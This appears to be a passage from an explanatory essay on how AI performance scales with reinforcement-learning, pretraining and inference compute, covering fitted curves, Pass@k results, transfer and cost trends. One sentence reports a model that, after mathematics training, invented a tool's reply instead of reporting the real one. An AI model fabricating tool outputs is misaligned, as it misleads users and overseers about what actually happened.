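| 3 to 32 | 9 | 4 |
| 32 to 316 | 1 | under 0.1 |

With B at 1, the middle tenfold increase in compute adds 21 points, the next adds 9, and the one after that adds 1. The curve stays within half a point of a straight line over the middle increase, so a developer who had only those results could reasonably call the returns log-linear and expect another 21 points from the next tenfold increase. The fitted values of B for mathematics ranged from 1.65 to 2.44, so the real curves were steeper in the middle and flattened sooner.

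To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The prediction closely matched the results. The test was easier than the doubling of compute suggests, because on the fitted curve the model had already made 93% of its possible gain at 50,000 hours and would reach 98% at 100,000. But the fit still had to estimate the ceiling, A, which it put at 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same stretch, and 74% when the researchers left out more of the early results.

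### What moves the ceiling

The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. Khatri and colleagues refitted it when they changed the training setup or used a larger model. The last column of the table follows from their fitted values.

| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain | GPU-hours to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 61% | 2,500 | 8,000 |
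| Longer attempts, up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,300 | 36,000 |
| Many more attempts per step | 64.5% | 10,900 | 40,000 |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 4,200 | 16,000 |

Repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about two points of each other, so the differences from the standard recipe are probably real. Longer attempts and larger batches raised the ceiling but needed more than four times as much compute to reach it, so both would have looked like mistakes in a short experiment. The larger model had the highest ceiling and overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Pretraining a larger model can therefore reduce the compute that later RL needs and make it more effective, so the resulting gain is hard to credit to RL alone.

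Some of the biggest changes came from fixing faults. The GPUs that generate attempts and the GPUs that adjust the parameters run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The size of the adjustment depends on the ratio of these probabilities, and small errors in it can spoil the training. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer on both groups of GPUs raised the early recipe's ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing the formula that turns advantages into adjustments also raised it by a large margin.

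Other choices, such as how to scale the advantages, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Training was faster when the chips generating attempts kept working with slightly outdated parameters instead of waiting for each update, because they spent less time idle.

The division between changes that raise the ceiling and changes that save compute is less clear than it first appeared. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, the standard recipe in the table, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceiling stayed within two points in almost every case, and each choice mostly affected speed. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. A single fault seems to have been enough to limit the early recipe but not the combined one. The early recipe became unstable after about 3,500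 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its attempts reached the length limit before producing an answer.

A fitted ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe, so it is weak evidence about the limits of RL in general. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on about 52,000 problems, dropping those that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. A model that has learned what it can from such a set might well improve again on a new one. But the curves do show, at least in this setting, that a developer can't keep improving the same model indefinitely by running the same training for longer.

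### Straight line or S-curve

Several reports from 2026 describe RL gains with a straight line instead. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark, a model it released in April, reported log-linear gains in training scores as the number of RL steps grew. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, cite this along with two academic papers that use the same law:

R = R₀ + b ln(C / C_ref)

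where C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. They compared it with the S-curve by training Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and then continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute.

Over the first 200 steps, the straight line and the S-curve fit the results almost equally well. Both explained more than 99% of the variation in the average score over five benchmarks, and between about 85% and 99% on individual benchmarks. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The run that included programming began to level off, as the S-curve predicted, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. At twice the compute, predictions remained accurate for mathematics and the average score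 but were less reliable for coding and planning.

Doubling compute is a small step on a logarithmic axis. For the run with programming, the line and S-curve fitted to AIME 2024 scores nearly coincide at the end of the first 200 steps. At 40,000 GPU-hours, roughly ten times the compute used by that point, the line would reach about 67% and the S-curve about 46%. A developer could not tell from the results of the first 200 steps which to expect.

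The fitted ceilings are just as uncertain when a run ends before the curve flattens. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fitting the same run against GPU-hours gives a ceiling of 48.5%, while fitting it against training steps gives 38%. The model scored 36.7% after 200 steps, so it had either about 1 point or about 12 points left to gain, depending on the fit. For the mathematics run, the best-fit ceiling on MATH500 was 100% because the fitting procedure allowed nothing higher.

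Cheng and colleagues also derive both laws from a mathematical model of training in which an AI system first picks a reasoning strategy and then carries it out, and RL gradually shifts probability towards strategies that work. They prove that each law approximates the resulting scores with an error that shrinks with the square of the range it has to cover. This explains why both fit so well, but any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range, so the proof gives no reason to trust either law far beyond the data. The proof also assumes a single training problem and a late stage at which the system no longer gets better at carrying out a strategy.

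The same uncertainty affects Ord's estimate that RL needs 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. He made it by extending straight lines on a few of OpenAI's charts, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that there is little data on RL scaling. If the lines are the middle of S-curves, as Ord presumes, RL could do better than his estimate for a while and much worse afterwards.

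### New ability or easier access to old ability

A reader of Ord's essay asked whether the pretrained version of xAI's Grok 4 could have matched the RL-trained version if given a hundred times the inference compute. If so, RL only saves money on inference. If not, RL raises the level of performance at which more inference compute stops helping, and a developer can't reach that level any other way with the same pretrained model.

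One test is to give the model many attempts at each problem, before and after RL. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 0.5% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second only 0.05%. Its average score with one attempt rises from 25% to 45%. With 1,024 attempts, its expected score falls from 99.7% to 70%, because the model used to solve the second problem almost every time and now usually fails. RL can therefore make a model much more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve at all.

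In experiments by Yue and colleagues (2025), as Cheng and colleagues summarise them, RL improved a model's results when it had few attempts, but the model without RL training did better when both had many. Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in ProRL (2025), after training a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. According to Khatri and colleagues, the training took about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and the model found solution strategies beyond its original capabilities.

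Cheng and colleagues found both patterns. They trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems and then sampled 1,024 attempts at each test question. In BoxNet, the only planning task in the table, the model must find a sequence of moves that brings coloured boxes to their targets.

| Model and benchmark | Pass@1, before and after RL | Pass@1024, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
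| Qwen, MATH500 | 73% → 87% | 98% → 97% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 16% → 33% | 90% → 83% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12% → 24% | 77% → 83% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 4% → 10% | 34% → 51% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18% → 21% | 67% → 60% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9% → 7% | 16% → 30% |

Pass@1024 fell in five of the six comparisons on mathematics, but these drops are weak evidence that the models lost any ability. Each AIME test has only 30 questions. Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 came from two questions, one of which it had originally solved in three of 1,024 attempts and the other in just one. AIME answers are also whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A weaker model whose guesses vary more could therefore score higher without being able to work out the answers.

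A valid plan in BoxNet is much harder to guess, and some of the changes there were very large. On one question, the model had to move a blue box to an adjacent square before it could deliver all three boxes. Gemma never managed this in 1,024 attempts before training, which puts its success rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. After training on mathematics, it succeeded 749 times. Losses can also be large. One programming question asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Qwen originally solved it 375 times, in at least one case by sorting the list first. After training on mathematics and programming, Qwen never solved it because every program it wrote was too slow.

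Cheng and colleagues had another language model sort Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy. In 16 attempts at each question, Qwen used an average of 3.2 strategies before RL and 2.7 after it. But 12.7% of the attempts after RL used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the 16 attempts before RL. Some of these strategies may not be new, because a strategy that a model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

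In their mathematical model, RL can produce all these results without creating any new strategies. The model has a fixed list of strategies, and training only changes how often the system picks each one. The system solves more problems when training favours the rare strategies that hard problems need, and fewer when training suppresses them. Because the model excludes new strategies by assumption, it can't be used to test whether real systems acquire any, but it does show that a higher Pass@1024 isn't enough to prove that they do.

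The distinction between creating new abilities and reweighting existing ones also blurs for long tasks. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. The chance of a complete solution is about 10⁻³⁰, so no realistic amount of sampling would find one. If RL raises the success rate to 99% per step, the chance becomes 37%. The model could already do every step, and RL only made it more likely to choose correctly each time, but for anyone using the model, the ability to finish the task is new. RL on long tasks could therefore matter a great deal for takeoff even if it only reweights existing abilities.

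### Transfer and the need for checkable tasks

Ord suspects that RL's low information yield makes its gains narrow. Pretraining covers nearly everything people write about, so models that improved on one test used to improve at other things nobody had targeted. RL has often produced deep but narrow skill. DeepMind hoped that training an agent on one Atari game would help it learn others, but it usually made learning them harder. Its Go program was better than any human player but couldn't play noughts and crosses.

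Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics alone had mixed effects on other tasks, and that these effects were hard to predict. After this training, Qwen improved on 8 of 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and got worse on 6. Its score on a test of planning rose from 54% to 66%, and on LiveCodeBench from 29% to 35%. Its score on a test of software tool use fell from 31% to 23%. In one case, it called a tool correctly but then invented the tool's reply and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. Scores on following instructions and on two tests of safe behaviour also fell.

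Gemma trained on the same problems but improved on only 4 of the 14 benchmarks, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14. Some of the differences are under a point and may be noise. Developers had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, while Qwen had only gone through pretraining, so part of Qwen's gain may come from learning how to present an answer. Even so, success in mathematics was a poor predictor of results on other tasks. Training the models to imitate a stronger model's solutions did more damage to other skills, especially in Gemma, which got worse on all 14 benchmarks.

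In their mathematical model, transfer depends on whether two tasks need the same strategies. Training on one problem makes its successful strategies more likely on other problems that the system represents in a similar way. This improves performance on a second task if those strategies work there too, but harms it if the task needs a strategy that training has made less likely. For instance, checking each step carefully could help with both mathematics and planning, but writing at length is a handicap when the task is to make one tool call and stop.

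If transfer is unreliable, developers have to train directly on the skills they want, using tasks whose answers can be checked reliably. An unreliable verifier does more harm in training than when a user relies on it only to pick an answer. The verifier in the earlier example, which passed ten wrong answers for every right one, would mostly reward mistakes. Training would make the model more likely to produce the kinds of wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

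Slow checks can also delay training. Many attempts can run at once, but each training step should build on the ones before it. If each attempt at a research task includes a day-long experiment, 1,000 steps take nearly three years no matter how many GPUs are available. Khatri and colleagues found that training still works well when attempts lag up to eight steps behind the latest parameters. If that also held for research tasks, overlapping the steps could cut the time to about four months.

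## How much pretraining, RL and inference compute buy relative to one another

Even for tasks that can be checked quickly and reliably, a developer has to divide its chips among RL, pretraining and inference. The best split depends on how much each kind of compute improves performance relative to the others, for example how much more RL compute it takes to match the gain from ten times the inference compute. Most public estimates of this ratio between RL and inference are based on a few charts from OpenAI.

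### The paired o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published at o1's launch, plots the model's accuracy on AIME against RL training compute in one chart and inference compute in another. Both charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis, and accuracy is based on a single answer per question, without voting. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but a 2025 version gives relative values, with each axis covering a factor of about 100.

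Ord compared how quickly o1's score rises with each kind of compute. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raises the score from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase, while the same increase in RL compute raises it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. He treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, so going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the RL compute, compared with 100 times the inference compute. In general, multiplying RL compute by x raises the score as much as multiplying inference compute by √x.

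The slope is part of an exponent in this calculation, so rounding it matters. At exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase, the 60-point climb takes about 4,300 times the RL compute. A chart from the o3 launch video gives a figure in between. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four powers of ten in training compute, with o1 covering the first three and o3 the last. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, or about 7,400 times the compute for 60 points. Epoch AI argues that the chart's compute axis must show RL compute alone, because a model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute would be unlikely to score 25% on AIME.

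Both charts come from one company and one mathematics contest. They may also mix the effects of the two kinds of compute. RL training tends to lengthen a model's reasoning, as it did with R1, and OpenAI's announcement gives no token counts for the points on the training chart. If o1 reasoned for longer as training went on, part of the rise on that chart came from inference compute, and RL at a fixed length of reasoning improves performance even less than Ord's figure suggests.

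### Checks on later models

By Ord's rule, using ten times as much RL compute should improve performance about as much as using three times as many tokens at inference. OpenAI's comparison of o1 and o3 fits this. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, and in the comparison o3 needs about a third as many tokens to reach the same accuracy.

Ord finds the same factor of three between o3 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, and says this would fit a further tenfold increase in RL compute. But OpenAI hasn't said how much RL compute GPT-5 used, so this comparison can't confirm the rule. RL did half as well as the rule predicts if the increase was a hundredfold, and as well as inference if it was only threefold.

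If *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, is right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o, then more pretraining doesn't explain the gains between them, though better training tasks and algorithms still might. Ord himself warned that comparisons of released models include every improvement the developer made, which makes RL look better than it is. If any such improvement contributed to the gain from o1 to o3, the tenfold increase in RL compute was worth less than a threefold increase in tokens.

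Companies other than OpenAI keep their training curves confidential. Ord infers from the similar quality of their models that none gets notably better returns from RL than OpenAI. Similar quality is fairly weak evidence for this, since companies with different returns could reach it by using different amounts of compute.

### Splitting the gains of one reasoning model

Ord also tried to separate the two effects within a single model. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. He extended the straight line through the reasoning model's scores back to the number of tokens the older model used. He attributes the gap between the line and the older model's score at that point to RL, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

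| Benchmark | Points from RL at equal tokens | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data and credited about half the improvement to each cause. They measured the effect of RL by turning off the reasoning model's thinking mode. Even with thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much as the older model before answering, so some of the gain they credited to RL came from extra tokens. Ord's method corrects for this. If Anthropic had also improved the base model, RL's share would be smaller still.

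The percentages are a better guide to what the gains cost than to what caused them. On MATH, Ord first credits RL with 6 points, then credits reasoning up to 30 times as long with another 28. But if the older model couldn't make use of 30 times the tokens, providing them before the RL training would not raise its score, and the training would then account for all 34 points. This may be close to the truth, because Epoch AI describes sharply diminishing returns from prompting models like the original GPT-4 to think for longer.

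When readers objected that RL also raises the level at which more inference stops helping, Ord largely agreed. But he replied that users still have to pay for the longer reasoning to get most of the benefit, so RL doesn't avoid rising costs per use. On the MATH problems, 6 points of the improvement add nothing to the cost of an answer after training, while the other 28 multiply it by up to 30.

### From two slopes to a GPT generation

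Ord next estimates how much RL compute would match the step from one GPT model to the next. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. He estimates that increasing training compute 100-fold helps about as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. By his rule from the o1 charts, matching a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute takes 1,000², or 1,000,000, times as much RL compute.

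Ord calls this an educated guess, and some parts of it are better supported than others. The size of the GPT steps is a rough historical pattern. The RL rate comes from measured curves, but these cover at most a 10,000-fold increase in compute, so applying the rate to a millionfold increase is an assumption. Ord also assumes that if two uses of compute produce equal scores on reasoning tests, they provide the same fraction of a GPT generation's improvement, although pretraining improved models at many things that RL on mathematics doesn't. He relies on two studies of older systems for the exchange rate between training and inference compute.

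Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, on the board game Hex. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and the amount of search can differ between training and play. On a 9 × 9 board, a version with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. If that rate holds for a second tenfold increase, 100 times the training compute is worth about 225 times the inference compute, well short of 1,000.

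*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examined five techniques, including search, repeated sampling and chains of thought. For tasks that involve sequential reasoning or divide into easier parts, it estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute would cut training compute by a factor of about 100. Ord's figure of 1,000 is the top of that range. The paper predates reasoning models. It also found that the exchange rate between training and inference compute can change with skill. In the board game Hex, ten times the training compute was worth about 40 times the search for weak players, while for strong players 40 times the training compute was worth only about 13 times the search. Near perfect play, the two were no longer interchangeable.

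Ord gave a wider range in an earlier essay on the policy consequences, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He used the same two studies to equate ten times the inference compute with roughly three to ten times the pretraining compute. By that estimate, 100 times the pretraining compute is worth between 100 and 10,000 times the inference compute, with 1,000 as the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

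MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from AI, made a more recent comparison using language models in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The paper reports that a model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond (1.6 million instead of 111,300), which is close to the rate in Hex. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller, since models with less training compute tend to have fewer parameters and use less compute per token.

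| Source of the training rate | Inference compute worth 100× pretraining | RL compute worth the same, by Ord's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end | 100× | 10,000× |
| MIRI, counting tokens | about 200× | about 40,000× |
| Jones | 225× | about 50,000× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Forethought, high end | 10,000× | 100,000,000× |

The Hex result also fits awkwardly into this chain because AlphaZero has no pretraining. It learns entirely by playing against itself, so all the training compute that Jones varied was RL compute. In Hex, ten times the RL compute was therefore worth 15 times the inference compute, compared with three times on Ord's reading of the o1 charts. The systems differ a lot, since AlphaZero's search gives its network something to learn from at every move, while a language model may get a single score for an attempt thousands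 of tokens long. Jones also used larger networks as compute grew. But if RL did so well in Hex, poor returns can't be a property of RL in general.

*Team Discussion* (2026), from The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, noted in April that nobody had done an independent quantitative audit of Ord's chain. However, his practical conclusion holds even if the middle link is off by quite a lot. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity. Even a 50,000-fold increase would require one new data centre for every four GPUs.

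### Why RL was cheap at first

Developers scaled RL quickly despite such poor returns because they started from very little. If RL compute is a fraction r of pretraining compute, then multiplying it by ten multiplies total training compute by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL compute before, relative to pretraining | RL compute after | Total training compute rises by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
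| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. Total training compute rises from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute, and users need only a third of the tokens for the same result. This is a very good trade for a company with many users.

If Ord's rate holds, a developer who increases RL compute tenfold only to save tokens cuts inference costs by about 68%. When RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining, the extra training costs 9% of a pretraining run, which the developer recovers if it would otherwise have spent at least 13% of the cost of pretraining on inference. When RL compute already equals pretraining, the extra training costs as much as nine pretraining runs. To recover that, the developer would otherwise have to spend more than the cost of 13 pretraining runs on inference, which is over six times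 what it had spent on training the model before the increase. Epoch AI expects developers to divide compute about equally between training models and serving them, and with that split the tenfold increase loses money. The case for more RL then depends mainly on tasks that the existing model can't do with any affordable amount of inference.

### How large RL's share has become

Few developers publish enough to calculate how much compute they used for RL relative to pretraining. Epoch AI collected what was available in May 2025. DeepSeek's R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL, which took about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. The figure was less than 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The Nvidia model scored about as well as R1 and o1, but both it and Microsoft's model had first been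 trained on reasoning written by other models, so these small percentages don't show that RL alone could have achieved the same results with so little compute.

In July 2025, a chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 showed RL compute about equal to pretraining compute. That November, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to this point but hadn't reached it. In his February 2026 thread with Tremlett, Ord guessed that RL compute could grow about tenfold before it equalled pretraining compute, and tenfold again after that, because OpenAI had already used ten times as much compute on GPT-4.5.

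Evidence from later in 2026 is thin. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on RL and related training for its Composer 1.5 model than it took to pretrain the base model. The post makes the same claim about all the leading developers, which is hard to verify while they keep the figures private.

An operation also costs more in RL than in pretraining, because RL has to generate its own training data, and chips do this less efficiently than they process existing text. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that RL runs at 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed and pretraining at 15% to 35%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operation costs twice as much in RL, so RL would match pretraining in cost with half as many operations.

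RL's share of training compute matters for forecasting because it determines how long RL compute can grow faster than the total. o3 came out four months after o1 with ten times the RL compute. Epoch AI calculated that growth at this pace would reach the limit of total training compute perhaps within a year, after which RL compute could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. On Ord's slope of 15 points per tenfold increase, tenfold growth every four months adds 45 points a year to the score on an AIME-like test, while fourfold growth a year adds about 9. Epoch AI said progress in reasoning models might slow once RL reached that limit. It also raised the possibility that better data and algorithms might have produced most of the gains so far, in which case progress could stay fast.

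### Whether the exchange rates are stable

Epoch AI returned to the question in a February 2026 reply to Ord. It accepts that when a model can already do a task with enough reasoning, adding inference is often more efficient than adding RL. It also suggests that Ord understates the returns to inference, because he mostly leaves out repeated attempts. But it puts little trust in the 10,000 figure, which comes from a few data points on a chart whose axes had no numbers. The relabelled chart fixes the problem with the axes, at least for relative amounts of compute, but adds no new data points.

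Epoch AI's more important objection is that better algorithms could make RL compute more effective. In one published comparison, a newer RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used method, on similar benchmarks. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the training budget, so it may have trained o1 and o3 inefficiently. If the RL slope doubled to 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, RL would be as effective as inference, and Ord's estimate of the increase in RL compute needed to match the gain from a GPT generation would fall from 1,000,000-fold to 1,000-fold. If total training compute kept growing fourfold a year and all the growth went to RL, a developer that started with equal RL and pretraining compute could achieve that gain in about four and a half years, instead of nine and a half. However, the published comparison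 used far less compute than o1 or o3, and a steeper curve may reach its ceiling sooner.

One of Ord's readers guessed that RL needs one and a half to two times as many powers of ten of compute as pretraining for the same gain, while Ord's reasoning implies three times as many. On the reader's guess, a gain equal to one GPT generation would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute. The reader argued that when RL was cheap, developers could add compute more easily than new tasks, so the models may have had too little variety to learn from. As compute becomes the larger expense, developers have more reason to spend on tasks, and returns should improve.

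None of these rates implies that a developer should put all its compute into whichever kind has the steepest slope. Suppose the score is

S = a + p log₁₀(P) + r log₁₀(R) + i log₁₀(I)

where P, R and I are the compute used for pretraining, RL and inference, and p, r and i are the points that a tenfold increase in each adds. Moving a small amount of compute from RL to pretraining gains in proportion to p/P and loses in proportion to r/R. The best division makes these equal, and likewise for inference, so the shares are in the ratio p : r : i. In Ord's chain, the same gain takes two powers of ten in pretraining, six in RL or three in inference, which makes the slopes 3 : 1 : 2. He suggests these proportions in the Tremlett and Ord thread, while expecting pretraining's share to fall as high-quality text runs out. Even with the worst slope, RL gets a sixth of the compute.

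The formula assumes that the three slopes don't affect one another. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this for pretraining and RL using chess, which needs less compute than language. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before moving, and trained them with RL on puzzles, rewarding them only if every move was right. Over the range they covered, the share of puzzles solved rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of RL compute, with a steeper slope for models with more pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

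More pretraining therefore raises the return to RL as well as the starting score, so a single exchange rate between the two can't hold at every scale. Shen and colleagues also found that the best share of compute for RL grows with the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. With fixed slopes, the share would have stayed the same. Part of the rise may come from keeping the model so small, since a small model gains less and less from more games, but in their fitted law the best share also rises when model size can vary.

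The result also depended on the scoring method. When models got 16 attempts at each puzzle, RL added little for the larger ones, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. The experiments were tiny, and the main comparison used at most about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations of pretraining, roughly a ten-thousandth of what R1 used for RL alone. But *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) also found, in experiments with language models, that returns to RL depend on the base model and training problems as well as total compute. The rate for o1 on AIME may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for a newer model learning a different skill.

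### The slowdown forecasts and the record of 2026

Ord predicted in November 2025 that a further 10 or 100 times as much RL compute might provide another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, and that RL could then no longer be scaled cheaply. In the Tremlett and Ord thread, he estimated that compute scaling would come to contribute about half as much to AI progress. He expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", because RL could still be scaled up and a lot of new computing capacity was about to arrive.

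Ord's reasoning is partly commercial. One reader expected users to pay much more for models that could complete longer and more valuable tasks. Ord replied that many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI, and that a thousandfold increase in inference would bring this to $1,000 a day. He thought ordinary users would pay at most about $10 a day in the near future. He was more open to large increases for industrial uses such as coding, but still sceptical.

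*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* objects that better algorithms and hardware alone multiply effective compute by ten about every 1.6 years. If that rate applied to RL, scores on an AIME-like test would rise by about 9 points a year on Ord's slope, with no increase in spending.

AI progress has not clearly slowed so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, kept rising at about 14 to 16 points a year through September 2026. This is some evidence against a sharp slowdown soon after the first rapid increases in RL compute, if those increases had ended by then. It is consistent with the view of Ord, who expected only a slight slowing in 2026.

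The index also doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Log-linear returns also produce steady gains while compute keeps multiplying, as it did in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures combine research, training and serving users, so spending on RL could have grown faster or slower than the total.

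Algorithms and training tasks improved over the same period, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI had fixed problems with its pretraining, which gave it another source of gains. Progress could therefore have stayed steady even if returns to compute were falling, because better methods made up the difference. A developer could measure those returns directly by training the same base model with very different amounts of RL and testing each version at the same number of tokens. The published o1 and o3 charts come closest to this, but they don't include token counts.

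Ord also cautions in the Tremlett and Ord thread that benchmarks have become less representative of general ability, because many test the same checkable skills that developers train with RL. Average benchmark scores could keep rising at the same rate while progress slowed on work that is harder to check, including parts of AI research.

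## Whether falling prices offset the rising cost of each gain

Comparisons between kinds of compute apply to the methods and chips available at a given time. A year later, the same score usually costs much less, because models need fewer tokens to reach it, smaller models have caught up with larger ones, and chips have improved. So although each gain in score costs a developer more than the last at any given time, the cost of reaching any particular score falls over time.

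### Moving along a curve that is itself moving

Suppose a unit of compute on the example benchmark costs $1 at first, and better models, software and chips cut the cost of every result by a factor of five each year.

| | Cost of 20% | Cost of 50% | Cost of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1 | $10 | $100 |
| After one year | $0.20 | $2 | $20 |
| After two years | $0.04 | $0.40 | $4 |

The cost of reaching any given score falls by a factor of 25 in two years. But if the score of the best model in use rises from 20% to 50% to 80% over that time, running that model costs $1, then $2, then $4, so the bill doubles every year for someone who always uses the best model.

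With a fixed budget of $1, the score goes from 20% to 41% to 62%. That is 21 points a year instead of 30, or 70% of the pace at the frontier. In general, if the cost of a fixed score falls by a factor f each year and the cost of the best score rises by a factor g, the frontier advances by b log₁₀(f × g) points a year and a fixed budget gains b log₁₀(f). The fixed budget therefore gets a share of frontier progress equal to

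ln f / (ln f + ln g)

Falling prices fully offset the rising cost of each gain only if g is 1 or less.

### How fast a fixed score gets cheaper

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score that December. GPT-5.2 used roughly a ninth as many tokens, but each one cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year, which is the low end of Epoch AI's very rough estimate that costs generally fall 5 to 10 times per year.

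The example also shows one reason costs fall. The smaller o4-mini needed its high reasoning setting to reach 27%, while GPT-5.2 reached it at its low setting. The first model to reach a score often does so near the limit of its ability, where each additional point costs the most. A stronger model can reach the same score lower on its curve, where each point costs less.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the trend more systematically. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, excluding any model that was both more expensive and less accurate than an earlier one. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year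 on the mock AIME (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold a year, but it rests on only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that the cost rose.

A price can fall because sellers accept lower profits, even if the model takes as much compute as before. To separate these two causes of falling prices, lower profits and lower compute use, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Competition should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of the hardware. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices to estimate how much algorithms had improved.

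| Source of the yearly fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Better algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The totals differ by a factor of two, but the algorithmic part is nearly the same on both tests and close to the threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI estimated for pretraining. For takeoff, the algorithmic part probably matters more than the total, because a developer that runs its own model on its own research doesn't pay its own profit margin and so saves nothing when margins fall. On the example benchmark, a 3.2-fold improvement adds about 15 points a year at constant compute.

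Part of that improvement lowers the cost of an answer by raising the developer's training costs. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation, which trains a cheaper model to reproduce a more expensive one's outputs, as algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that distillation and longer training use more training compute to save compute at inference. Citing Villalobos and Atkinson, it estimates that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

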